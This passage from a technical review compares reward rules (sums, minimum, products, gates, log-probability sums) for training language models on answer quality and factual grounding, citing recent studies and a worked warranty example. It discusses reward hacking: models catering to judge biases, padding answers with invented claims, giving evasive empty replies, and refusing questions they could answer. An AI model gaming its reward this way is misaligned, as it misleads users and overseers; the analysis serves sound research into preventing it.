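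Mahmoud and colleagues trained every model with a sum, so their experiments cannot show how much of this is due to the sum. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* holds the rubric fixed and varies the rule, and therefore attributes the problem to the rule. But one of its side experiments supports Mahmoud and colleagues. It kept the weighted sum and added one criterion to every rubric, that the response should answer what was asked, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly matching the 34.9 achieved by grouping the original criteria. Adding the same criterion to ProRubric raised its score from 36.8 to 43.1.

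The comparison is a little unfair because the new criterion measures almost exactly what the clinicians' criteria measure, and the researchers leave it out of their method for that reason. Still, the result suggests that both explanations are partly right. A sum does more damage when the rubric omits something important, and adding the missing criterion helps under either rule. For q and g, this means a developer should worry more about a reward made only of fluency and completeness than about one that also includes grounding, whichever rule combines them.

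The model may also learn its judge's biases. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, where the bias might favour long or flattering answers. Hacking occurs when training raises the bias term instead of true quality. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) likewise defines hacking as catering to the training judge, and measures it by how much higher that judge scores the model than a stronger judge from another family does.

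Something similar happened in the ProRubric experiment. When a judge from the same family as the training judge scored the answers, coverage rose by 17.7 points and appropriateness fell by 8.2. An outside judge's scores for the same answers showed a gain of 5.5 and a loss of 28.1. Appropriateness fell under both judges, so bias cannot explain the whole loss, but a developer who evaluates with a judge from the training judge's family is likely to underestimate it.

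Judge errors also limit what a conjunctive rule can do. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the kind of mistake. In about a third, the criterion required two things and the judge accepted an answer that had only one. In ProRubric, the judge gives one verdict on a whole group of requirements. If it makes the same kind of mistake, it may pass answers that the rule is meant to reject.

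### Credit that should depend on grounding

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, describe a more specific fault of the sum. Some criteria deserve credit only if another criterion is met. For example, credit for using evidence should shrink when factual grounding fails, but a flat sum adds it anyway. They call this false credit propagation, and it can happen even when the judge's verdict on each criterion is reasonable on its own.

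Answer A is a clear case. Its q of 0.95 includes credit for covering the claim procedure, but the six steps it gives are invented, so the coverage is of no use to a reader.

Their remedy is to record in advance which criteria depend on which, and to discount a criterion's score when its prerequisite looks doubtful. With one prerequisite, the formula is:

adjusted score = score × (p + (1 − p) × λ)

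Here p is the estimated chance that the prerequisite holds, and λ is the share of credit kept if it does not. Lv and colleagues set λ to 0.2 for strong prerequisites. If grounding were a strong prerequisite for quality and p were A's grounding score, A's quality would count as 0.95 × (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.2), or about 0.42.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 66.4 on benchmarks for medicine, writing and law when trained with the flat sum. It averaged 64.0 with the hard rule, which removes all credit when a prerequisite fails, and 72.6 with the soft version. The rules ranked in the same order for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (66.6, 64.1 and 73.9). In 300 human-labelled cases, the hard rule kept 23% of the credit that answers deserved, while the soft rule kept 65%. This is probably because judges make mistakes, and under the hard rule, a judge who wrongly fails one prerequisite removes all the credit that depends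 on it.

So the strict rule did worse than the flat sum here, whereas grouping beat it in the ProRubric experiment. The studies used different dependencies and measured different things. Lv and colleagues scored their models on the benchmarks' rubrics, much as the coverage score does, and coverage rose under a plain sum anyway. Their figures do not show whether the flat sum also caused the kind of hidden damage that the clinicians' criteria exposed. People who compared 250 matched pairs of answers preferred the soft rule's answer in 73% of the pairs that were not ties, but they were judging how well the answers fitted the rubric and were not domain experts checking facts.

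The wording of the rubric also mattered. When the researchers wrote each prerequisite into the text of the criterion that depended on it and kept the flat sum, the average over both models rose from 66.5 to 70.2. The soft rule reached 73.3, so rewording alone gave more than half of that improvement.

### Rewards that add correctness and grounding

Two other studies used weighted sums in which support from evidence was one of the terms. Neither sum led to less faithful answers.

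In Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EvidenceRL*, the main task was to read a hospital patient's record and give five ranked heart diagnoses with reasons. The reward was:

reward = format + correctness + 2 × grounding

The format term checks that the output is machine-readable. The correctness term compares the diagnoses with those on record. For grounding, a separate model estimates how strongly parts of the record support or contradict the stated reasoning. All three terms run from 0 to 1. Leaving format aside, the score is a weighted mean with two thirds of the weight on grounding, so a wrong diagnosis whose reasoning is fully supported by the record scores twice as high as a right one whose reasoning the record contradicts.

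Tamo and colleagues also trained models without the grounding term, so we can see what each part of the sum did. Accuracy is an F1 score over the top three diagnoses, and grounding is scored from −100 to 100.

| Model | Measure | Untrained | Format and correctness only | With grounding added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Accuracy | 37.0 | 57.5 | 54.5 |
| | Grounding | 45.3 | 56.4 | 77.0 |
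| Gemma-3-4B | Accuracy | 44.2 | 49.7 | 46.8 |
| | Grounding | 34.3 | 39.4 | 54.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Accuracy | 46.5 | 54.2 | 49.3 |
| | Grounding | 21.5 | 25.8 | 38.0 |

Adding grounding to the summed reward raised grounding by 12 to 21 points and lowered accuracy by 3 to 5 points. Grounding also improved a little when the reward ignored it, although the argument about easy points implies that it should have fallen. The reason may be that correctness was hard to fake in this study. The reward compared the diagnoses with known answers, so a model could not earn more by sounding thorough.

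A heavy weight on grounding favours the opposite failure, empty answers like D. The task also left little room for these, because the model always had to name five diagnoses and give reasons.

On a second task, bar examination questions, Llama-3.1-8B gave correct and well-supported answers 41.0% of the time after training, up from 18.8%. Correct answers that the evidence contradicted fell from 12.8% to 4.3%. Its accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.7%, a small difference that could be chance with 173 test questions.

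Some of the improvement in grounding may be specific to the scorer that measured it, which also supplied the training reward. When Tamo and colleagues rescored the diagnoses with a different scorer, the share that were both wrong and contradicted by the record had fallen by only 0.3 to 1.8 points across five models. With the original scorer, the fall for Llama-3.2-3B was 9.2 points. They note that the second scorer had no biomedical training, which could explain part of the difference.

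The weighted sum was not always the best way to improve grounding. The researchers also trained models to prefer the best-grounded of several answers, ignoring correctness. Gemma-3-4B scored 68.9 on grounding with this method and 54.0 with the sum, at almost the same accuracy. On Llama-3.2-3B, the sum was far better for both grounding and accuracy. The preference method also let small models imitate answers from stronger ones.

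Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, put most of the weight on the other term. Their agents make a decision for a user, such as which financial product to choose, while reading material that someone has manipulated. The reward for these tasks is:

R = −1 + (2 − η)D + ηF

D is 1 if the decision matches the one that the trustworthy evidence supports, and 0 otherwise. F is how well that evidence supports the agent's stated reasons, on average. With η = 0.5, a right decision scores 1 with full support and 0.5 with none, while a wrong decision scores −0.5 with full support and −1 with none. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the formula is 0.75D + 0.25F, a weighted mean that gives grounding a quarter of the weight. Under GRPO, a model would learn the same thing from either form.

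On the cheap-points argument, this reward looks risky, because a model can collect three quarters of the credit without any supported reasons. Yet faithfulness rose more than decision accuracy in all three models:

| Model | Right decisions, before and after | Support for reasons, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 53.7% → 65.7% | 62.0% → 90.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 58.6% → 71.3% | 70.6% → 98.6% |
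| Marin-8B-Instruct | 51.6% → 80.5% | 46.3% → 95.4% |

In this task, grounding seems to have been the easier criterion to satisfy. Part of the gain came from giving fewer reasons, and between 15% and 23% of the trained models' replies gave only one. Since F is an average over the stated reasons, dropping a doubtful one raises it. Huang and colleagues also looked at correct decisions alone and concluded that the models had become better at selecting evidence too. But F scores each reason separately and does not measure whether the reasons together justify the decision. A sum can therefore push a model towards either brief, safe statements or padding, depending on which criterion is easier to satisfy in the task.

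None of the comparisons above is a direct test of the minimum against the mean on answer quality and grounding, so it is uncertain whether the minimum would have done better in these two studies. In the second study, the minimum would have given a right but unsupported decision 0 instead of 0.5. It would also have given every wrong decision 0, however good the reasons behind it. The untrained models chose wrongly in over 40% of cases, and whenever all the sampled decisions in a group were wrong, every answer would have scored 0 and the model would have learned nothing from that group.

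Both studies also had a known right answer for scoring quality, which many document question-answering systems lack. The arrangement that gave answer A its 0.95 is riskier, because the judge scores quality with neither the source nor a reference answer, so an invented claim can easily raise q. The closest evidence of what training on such a reward might do comes from Mahmoud and colleagues, who found that completeness rose while factual correctness fell.

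## What strict rules cost faithful but incomplete answers

Strict rules protect readers from answers like A, but they can also withhold credit from an answer that is correct but incomplete. Whether that is a mistake depends on why the answer is incomplete.

### Three kinds of incomplete answer

Answer B correctly names the three covered faults and nothing else. It is a useful partial answer because the owner learns something true and can ask about the rest. Answer D is an evasion because the document contains everything the owner asked for and D gives none of it.

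An answer can also be short because the source contains nothing more on the question. Suppose the owner asks whether the warranty passes to the buyer if she sells the dishwasher, and the document never mentions this. "The warranty doesn't mention this" is then the best possible answer, although it tells her as little about the warranty as D does. But an answer like this can be false, as was the refusal in the earlier example about adding a second floor, where one of the retrieved passages did give a price. A judge has to read the source to know whether such an answer is true.

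When a scoring rule treats partial answers as evasions, a model gains nothing by stating the part it knows. The opposite mistake, treating evasions as partial answers, lets a model score safely while saying almost nothing. Treating a truthful admission of missing information as an evasion may do the most harm to grounding, because the model's most likely alternative is to make something up.

For example, a quality judge without access to the source might give the true admission a q of 0.10, the same as D. A rival answer states two true facts about the warranty and then invents a rule that it passes to any buyer. Its g is 0.67, and its q might be 0.90. The rival scores higher than the admission under both the minimum (0.67 to 0.10) and the mean (0.78 to 0.55). The error is in q, and neither combining rule can correct it. A judge that had the source and found no answer to the question there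 could give the admission a q of 1.00, and the admission would win under both rules.

### The incentive to pad a partial answer

The minimum can also reward padding, as the earlier example of B with an invented warranty term showed. The table extends that example to compare true and invented additions. It assumes that each added statement raises q by 0.10, a smaller gain than in the earlier example. The gain is the same for true and invented statements because the quality judge can't tell them apart.

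| Version of B | q | g | Minimum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| One true statement added | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| One invented statement added | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| Two invented statements added | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Three invented statements added | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The minimum is 0.50 whether the statement is true or invented. It therefore doesn't favor the correct warranty term over an invented one, even when a model can find the correct term, and a model that can't find it raises its score by making one up. The score stops rising after two invented statements, when q and g are equal, and B then has the same scores as the mediocre answer C.

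If g were all-or-nothing, the first invented claim would take the minimum to 0 and remove the incentive to pad. But such a strict reward can also give every answer in a group the same score, which leaves training without a signal. All of this is inferred from the formulas. None of the studies below trained a model on the minimum of q and g, so nobody has measured how often a model would pad in this way.

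### FACTS Grounding as a working conjunctive rule

The two versions of Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark, from January and December 2025, show how a conjunctive rule treats incomplete answers. Both require a grounded response to also be "eligible", meaning sufficiently responsive to the request.

To test eligibility in the first version, Jacovi and colleagues gave three judges (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) the request, the response and a baseline response. Each judge listed the instructions in the request, ranked them by importance, checked whether the response met each one, and reported no issues, minor issues or major issues. The benchmark disqualified a response only if all three judges reported major issues. Jacovi and colleagues chose this lenient test to remove only the worst responses and keep the focus on grounding.

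The examples of ineligible responses are all evasions. One is the vague reply about wind energy. Another answers a request for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter with "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." A third answers a question about the main causes of the Great Depression by saying that it had many causes and effects.

B is harder to judge because it fully answers only one part of a three-part question. One judge might call that a major issue and another a minor one, but a single lenient judge is enough for B to pass. B would therefore probably get the same full credit as a complete answer, while A and C would get none. So this conjunctive rule is strict about grounding but requires little completeness, and it doesn't penalize incompleteness in responses that meet that requirement.

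The bar for eligibility may be even lower than Jacovi and colleagues intended. On 450 labelled responses, single judges appear to have missed 63% to 81% of the ineligible ones, and requiring all three judges to agree that a response is ineligible means that more of them pass.

The effect on scores was correspondingly small. Averaged over all judges and requests, scores fell by 0.4 points for o1-preview at the least and 2.9 for Gemini 1.5 Flash at the most. The two models with the lowest grounding scores lost the least, partly because disqualifying a response changes the score only if a judge had found it grounded. Gemini 2.0 Flash overtook Gemini 1.5 Flash at the top of the ranking, but its lead of 83.6% to 82.9% was smaller than the 1.8-point margins of error.

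The benchmark can't show how the rule treats responses that correctly say the document doesn't contain the answer, because its human writers produced only requests that the document could answer.

For the second version, Cheng and colleagues kept the requests but changed the judges to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. They don't report scores before disqualification, so the effect of the eligibility test on newer models is unknown. In their December 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%), GPT-5 (69.6%) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%). The table predates the strongest current models. Two of the four were also judges, and in the first version models rated their own responses about 3% higher on average.

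The same suite's image benchmark measures more directly how often a strict rule rejects faithful but incomplete answers, because it counts a response as accurate only if it passes both the coverage test and the contradiction test. Cheng and colleagues report the pass rate for each test and for both together, so subtracting the joint rate from one test's rate gives the share of responses that passed that test and failed the other.

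| Model | Passed both | No contradiction, but facts missing | Facts covered, but a contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.9% | 11.9% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5 | 44.1% | 20.6% | 15.8% |
| Grok 4 | 25.7% | 6.3% | 32.1% |

The conjunctive rule scores the faithful but incomplete responses in the third column zero. These are about a fifth of GPT-5's responses. If each response earned half a point for each test it passed, GPT-5 would score 62.3%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 63.3% and Grok 4 44.9%. The stricter rule therefore puts Grok 4 further behind the other two but barely changes how GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro compare.

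These figures count the responses that lose credit but don't measure how useful those responses were. The column includes both partial answers and evasions, and avoiding contradiction is a weaker condition than grounding. The coverage test also allows some omissions. When Cheng and colleagues checked the judge against people, they set the pass mark at half the essential facts, so B, with three of its six, would be exactly at the pass mark.

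### Rewarding factual support alone

An eligibility test matters more in training, where a model has many chances to discover that short or irrelevant answers are easy to support.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, whose first version appeared in August 2025, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write long answers to factual questions. The model had no source text. A program called VeriScore extracted the checkable claims from each answer and looked for support in web search results. The share of claims with support, called precision, therefore resembles g with the web as the source. An answer in the wrong format got −1, and any other answer got:

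reward = F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × P

T is the number of claims, and F is the number of those claims that have support. P is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards precision, the second rewards detail, and the third rewards general quality and relevance.

The 1 added to T prevents division by zero, but it also lowers the first term for short answers. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that at the same precision, an answer with more claims gets a higher first term. If we count the statements in the warranty answers as claims, the first term is 0.75 for B, 0.50 for C and D, and 0.27 for A. D has perfect precision but gets only half credit, and a judge's preference for C would put C ahead of D.

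Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained versions of the model with different terms switched on. The last column gives the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
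| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and preference (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The paper warns that a reward for precision alone makes answers shorter, because a model can produce one correct fact far more easily than fifty. In this table, however, the number of supported claims rose while relevance fell. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes was replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. Adding the detail term without the preference term made this problem worse, because general facts also count as detail.

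Answers did get shorter elsewhere in the study. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers had the model write ten answers to each question and trained it to imitate the most precise one. Precision rose to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5. Selecting for precision favours answers that leave out doubtful claims, and some of those claims are true.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues measured both the amount of supported detail and a general preference, and they found a loss when the reward covered only precision. A weight of 0.1 on preference was enough to reverse the loss, which suggests that a reward for grounding needs at least a small term for q. However, they did not measure how much of each question an answer covered, and no people checked the answers.

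Amatya and colleagues obtained much smaller gains when they tried to reproduce the method in October 2026:

| Test set | Measure | Original study | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Precision | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
| | Supported claims | 10.3 → 14.8 | 12.1 → 10.9 |
| General factual requests | Precision | 60.2% → 79.7% | 61.9% → 64.7% |
| | Supported claims | 30.7 → 36.9 | 20.0 → 18.1 |

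The precision gains were about a tenth of the published ones, and detail fell instead of rising. This is weak evidence against the method, because the run used only 400 training steps, about 11% of the original number, and adjusted a small set of added weights rather than the whole model. Amatya and colleagues say the result shows only what a tenth of the training budget can do. Their first run also omitted the preference term by mistake, but a second run with the full reward gave almost the same results, so they could not detect any benefit from the term at this scale.

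More generally, they point out that the reward can credit a true claim even if it has nothing to do with the question. They found at least one supported but irrelevant claim in 36% of the trained model's biographies, and the reward tended to rise with the number of such claims. That rate was no higher than for the other methods that wrote long answers, so the run does not show that training increased the padding. But precision can still overstate usefulness. When the researchers counted only relevant claims, the model's precision on general requests fell from 62.4% to 47.1%, slightly below the untrained model's 49.1%.

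Another method in the comparison, FAITH, produced almost empty answers. Its biographies averaged 3 words and 0.4 supported claims, compared with 274 words and 12.0 supported claims for the untrained model. It still had the highest precision on biographies, 37.4% against 35.1% for the untrained model. The answers probably shrank mainly because the model had learned to imitate short ones, since the shrinkage appeared before reinforcement learning began.

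FAITH's precision on general requests was 10.1% when answers with no claims counted as zero and 78.1% when the researchers left them out. A developer who computes the grounding score g as a share has to choose one of these conventions, or an empty reply may score far higher or lower than intended.

### An all-or-nothing factual reward

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used a stricter and simpler reward. They collected web pages for each prompt in advance, and during training a judge compared the whole response with relevant passages from those pages. The reward was 0 if the judge found any contradiction and 1 otherwise.

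This rule penalises only contradictions, so an invented remark about something the passages don't mention could pass. A would get 0 because its five-year term contradicts the document's 24 months. B would get 1, so the rule doesn't penalise a faithful answer for being partial. But D and a plain "I don't know" would also get 1. The reward itself doesn't favour B over D, and only a penalty for drifting too far from the untrained model counteracts this.

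The researchers compared this reward with two others on Qwen3-8B: a judge's rating of overall quality and the share of claims that VeriScore marked as supported. AlpacaEval is a test in which a judge compares answers to general requests.

| Reward used in training | Wrong claims in long answers | AlpacaEval | Average of ten general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 61.9% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
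| Overall quality | 65.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| Share of claims supported | 40.6% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| All-or-nothing | 37.5% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

The reward for overall quality is the closest to training on q alone, and it slightly increased the share of wrong claims. The all-or-nothing reward reduced that share the most and largely preserved the model's performance in conversation, reasoning and coding. The smaller Qwen3-4B showed the same pattern, with the general average falling only from 58.7 to 58.2.

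In the paper's results for biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. So the answers became much shorter mainly by losing errors. This is the most encouraging result in this section for a developer worried about incomplete answers, although a count of correct claims does not show whether they were the ones the user needed.

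The comparison with the continuous reward is less conclusive than it looks because that reward appears to have included only the share of supported claims, without the preference term that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found necessary. The drop in AlpacaEval scores may be due as much to the missing term as to partial credit. The researchers also stopped training when the score on any general test fell by more than 10%, which limited the possible damage.

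The researchers attribute the better result both to judging the response as a whole and to giving no partial credit. Binary scoring alone was not enough, since general quality still suffered when they gave a response 1 if at least half its claims had support and 0 otherwise. Quality also suffered when they rewarded the share of claims that nothing contradicted, because the model wrote true but less relevant statements.

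In one test with a weak drift penalty of 0.001, the model learned, as feared, to write brief, uninformative replies, which kept errors low but lost comparisons on AlpacaEval. A penalty three times as strong prevented this. The main 8B run used the weaker penalty and its answers stayed informative, so the right strength probably varies between models. A developer would have to find it by checking completeness during training, because the problem would not show up in the reward.

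### Rewarding abstention without encouraging blanket refusal

When a model doesn't know the answer, an abstention such as "I don't know" is better than an invented answer. But rewarding abstentions too generously can teach the model to refuse questions it could have answered. The balance depends on the rewards for a right answer, an abstention and a wrong answer. From these we can calculate how confident a model must be before answering gets a higher average reward than abstaining.

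*TruthRL* (2025) compares a two-valued reward with a three-valued one. The two-valued reward gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, so an abstention scores the same as a wrong answer. The three-valued reward gives abstentions 0 instead. If a GRPO group contains two abstentions and two wrong answers, every advantage is zero under the two-valued reward. Under the three-valued reward, the abstentions get an advantage of +1 and the wrong answers get −1.

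With the three-valued reward, if a model has probability p of being right, its expected reward for answering is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, so it should abstain when p is below one half. During training with this reward, abstention rose on one set of questions and fell on another.

*FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) bases its rewards on the model's performance before training. If the model initially answers a share x₀ of questions correctly and hallucinates on a share y₀, a correct answer earns y₀, a hallucination earns −x₀ and a needless refusal earns 0. Answering then has a positive expected reward when p, the probability of being correct, is above x₀/(x₀ + y₀), the model's original accuracy on the questions it attempted.

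The table compares these rewards with the all-or-nothing reward and with KnowRL's, another method that Amatya and colleagues reproduced. The values are for a question that has an answer, and the table includes only the correctness part of KnowRL's reward.

| Reward | Right | Abstains | Wrong | Abstaining pays more when p is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TruthRL*, two-valued | +1 | −1 | −1 | Never |
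| *TruthRL*, three-valued | +1 | 0 | −1 | 1/2 |
| KnowRL | +2 | +1 | −1 | 2/3 |
| All-or-nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *FaithRL* | y₀ | 0 | −x₀ | x₀/(x₀ + y₀) |

In four of Amatya and colleagues' KnowRL runs, the model ended up refusing 97% to 100% of questions. With the same reward, refusals stayed near 0.2% when they first trained the model on example answers and used a lower learning rate. The formula therefore shows which behavior the reward favors, but the starting model and training settings affect how far the model shifts toward it.

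The all-or-nothing reward favours abstaining whenever the model is not certain, but it did not make the model refuse every question. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that the trained Qwen3-8B abstained on 55% of questions in PopQA, a set of short factual questions. Wrong answers fell from 71% to 27%, and correct answers fell from about 20% to 18%. When the researchers told the model to guess, it was as accurate as before training, so it had not lost the knowledge.

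Under *FaithRL*'s reward, how confident a model should be before answering depends on how good it already is. A model that starts with 60% correct and 30% hallucinated answers should answer only when p, its chance of being correct, is above two thirds, but for a model that starts with 30% correct and 60% hallucinated, the threshold is one third. Gui and colleagues intend this, since a weak model has more to gain from learning to answer correctly. But a developer who considers an invented warranty term worse than no answer may not want to encourage a weak model to answer when it is less likely to be right.

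The method does distinguish a true admission that evidence is missing from an evasion. Its questions come with documents, and the researchers know whether those documents contain the necessary evidence. A refusal scores as much as a correct answer when the evidence is missing, and 0 when it is present. To use the method on ordinary help pages or contracts, a developer would have to label whether they contain the evidence for each question.

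Gui and colleagues also prove that a model trained only to be correct eventually stops refusing, while one trained only to avoid hallucinations eventually refuses everything. Training a model to use exactly the evidence the question requires keeps its refusals at a level that depends on its ability. The proof assumes that a model using all the required evidence answers correctly, and that one using only required evidence never hallucinates. These assumptions held more than 80% of the time in the researchers' tests.

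*FaithRL* also accounts for incomplete work inside a wrong answer. A verifier checks each reasoning step against the evidence. If the answer has a negative advantage, the update penalises supported steps less than unsupported ones, so the model is less likely to unlearn a valid first step because of a later mistake. If the answer has a positive advantage, unsupported steps receive less credit. On three sets of questions that each require several facts, *FaithRL* lowered hallucinations by 4.7 points and raised correct answers by 1.6 points on average, compared with earlier reinforcement-learning methods.

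The way a test counts abstentions can also mislead. When Amatya and colleagues checked KnowRL's published model on 500 questions, its reported accuracy rose from 2.00% to 5.71%, although the number of correct answers fell from nine to two. Accuracy rose because it excluded refusals, which increased from 10% to 93% of questions. Counting every question avoids this problem but favours guessing. Cheng and colleagues report that o3 beat GPT-5 by 57.0% to 55.7% on questions that models answer from memory, but GPT-5 was right more often when it answered (64.3% against 58.2%). GPT-5 declined to answer 13.3% of the questions, and o3 declined 1.9%.

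The rewards in *TruthRL* and *FaithRL* treat each final answer as correct, wrong or an abstention, so they have no category for B, which answers one part of a question and leaves out two. They address the choice between admitting ignorance and inventing an answer, and the harm to partial answers remains unmeasured.

Developers could extend *TruthRL* by applying its three values to each fact instead of the whole answer, though none of these studies tested this. In the warranty example, B would get +3 for three correct facts, and C would get +1 for three correct facts and two inventions. D would get 0, and A would get −4 for three correct facts and seven inventions. That ranking (B, C, D, A) may be closer to what many developers want than the ranking produced by either the minimum or the mean. But the score is still a sum, so enough correct facts could offset a dangerous invention.

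## Rules between the minimum and the mean: products, log-probability sums and gates

In the warranty example, the mean ranks A above C, and the minimum ranks C above B. Developers who want to avoid both results can multiply the two scores, take their geometric or harmonic mean, or use a gate.

| Answer | q | g | Product | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Gate: q if g ≥ 0.9, otherwise 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
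| A (confident, unfaithful) | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.285 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0 |
| B (faithful, incomplete) | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| C (mediocre on both) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| D (faithful, useless) | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

The geometric mean ranks the answers B, C, A, D, so it avoids both results. But B leads C by only 0.03, and a judge who gave B a quality score of 0.35 would reverse their order.

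The product ranks answers in the same order as the geometric mean, which is its square root. But the two can rank systems differently when scores are averaged over many answers. If one system writes perfect answers half the time and scores zero otherwise, while another always writes answers like C, the first has the higher average product (0.50 to 0.36) but the lower average geometric mean (0.50 to 0.60).

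The harmonic mean ranks the answers C, B, A, D, as the minimum does, but C's lead over B shrinks from 0.20 to 0.03. This rule suits a developer who wants to balance the two criteria without ignoring the higher score.

The gate is stricter than the minimum on A and C. It is the only rule in the table that ranks D, which is useless but harmless, above A. It fits the view that no amount of quality can make up for poor grounding. But it gives A and C the same score, although A has seven unsupported statements and C has two. Differences in grounding between answers that pass don't affect the score either.

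### What a product rewards

Whether a product rises or falls depends on the proportional changes in quality and grounding, not on the point changes that determine the mean. In the earlier example, adding an invented sentence to B raised quality by half and lowered grounding by a quarter, so the product rose from 0.40 to 0.45 even though the mean fell. If the sentence had raised quality only to 0.50, the product would have fallen to 0.375.

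This means the product protects grounding least in nearly empty answers, where a small gain in quality is proportionally large. If D adds one invented statement, its grounding falls from 1.00 to 0.50. The product stays the same if D's quality rises from 0.10 to 0.20, and increases if quality rises further. The gate gives all these padded answers a score of zero.

Weights are more useful in a product than in a mean. With a weight of w on grounding, the weighted geometric mean is:

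score = q^(1 − w) × g^w

At w = 0.7, B scores 0.76, C 0.60, D 0.50 and A 0.42. This order may be close to what many developers want, and it holds for any weight between about 0.65 and 0.78. The weighted mean gives the same order only in a narrow range around 0.55. Under the geometric mean, A's score falls quickly as the weight on grounding rises, while D's low quality still keeps it below C. The exact range depends on the invented scores, but the geometric mean gives a developer more room to find a suitable weight.

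### Why summing log-probabilities aims at answers that are good on everything

People usually justify using a product by intuition about balance. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) derive a rule very close to a product from a stated training goal.

Let x be the prompt, y an answer, and π₀(y|x) the probability that the model writes y before this training. Let G = 1 mean that the answer is good on some property. The goal is a model that writes what the starting model would write, given that the answer is good. By Bayes' rule:

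p(y | x, G = 1) ∝ π₀(y|x) × p(G = 1 | x, y)

So each answer's original probability is multiplied by the chance that it is good, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1.

Training of this kind usually maximises the expected reward u minus a penalty, γ times the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's outputs have moved from where they started. A known result gives the best possible model under that objective:

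π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) × exp(u(x, y) / γ)

When γ is 1, the two expressions match if exp(u) equals the chance that the answer is good. The right reward is therefore the logarithm of that probability:

u(x, y) = log p(G = 1 | x, y)

With other values of γ, the probability is raised to the power 1/γ, so a weaker penalty concentrates the model on the best answers.

For several properties, the goal is an answer that is good on all of them, and the reward is the log of the probability that all hold at once. If the judgements are independent given the prompt and the answer, that probability is the product of the separate ones. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

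u(x, y) = log p₁ + log p₂ + …

If q and g were such probabilities, the reward would be log q + log g, which ranks answers as the product does. Suppose the starting model writes the four warranty answers equally often. With γ = 1, the ideal trained model would write A 25% of the time, B 35%, C 31% and D 9%. With γ = 0.1, it would write A 2% of the time, B 72%, C 25% and D almost never. A strong penalty, such as γ = 1, therefore leaves many answers like A even with the intended reward.

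One step remains, because reward models do not usually output probabilities. They learn from people's choices between pairs of answers, and under the standard Bradley-Terry model only the difference between two rewards has a meaning:

chance that people prefer y to y′ = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Wang and colleagues therefore pick a reference answer for each prompt and count an answer as good if people would prefer it to the reference. The reward for each property becomes log σ(r − r_ref), which is nearly a straight line well below the reference and nearly flat well above it. Moving an answer from 3 points below the reference to 2 below adds 0.92 to the reward, while moving it from 2 above to 3 above adds 0.08.

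Their worked example compares a balanced answer, with a 0.9 chance of being good on each of two properties, with a lopsided one, with chances of 0.45 and 0.99. A raw reward, measured from the reference, is the logarithm of the odds. The balanced answer has odds of 9 and 9, and the lopsided one has odds of 9/11 and 99. Both pairs multiply to 81, so the sums of raw rewards are equal and training on them would not favour either answer. The sums of log-probabilities correspond to joint chances of 0.81 and about 0.45. Training on these sums with γ = 1 raises the probability of the balanced answer relative to the lopsided one by a factor of about 1.8.

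The example is weaker evidence against the mean rule than it appears, because the ordinary mean of the two probabilities already favours the balanced answer, by 0.90 to 0.72. The tie arises because raw rewards have no ceiling, so a step from 0.9 to 0.99 adds a lot to the score. Wang and colleagues show the same effect with a single property. Raising an answer's chance of being good from 0.99 to 0.999 makes that answer about 10 times as likely under the raw reward, but only 1.01 times as likely under the log-probability. A developer whose q and g are already capped at 1 has less to gain from the transformation.

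### Whether quality and grounding are independent

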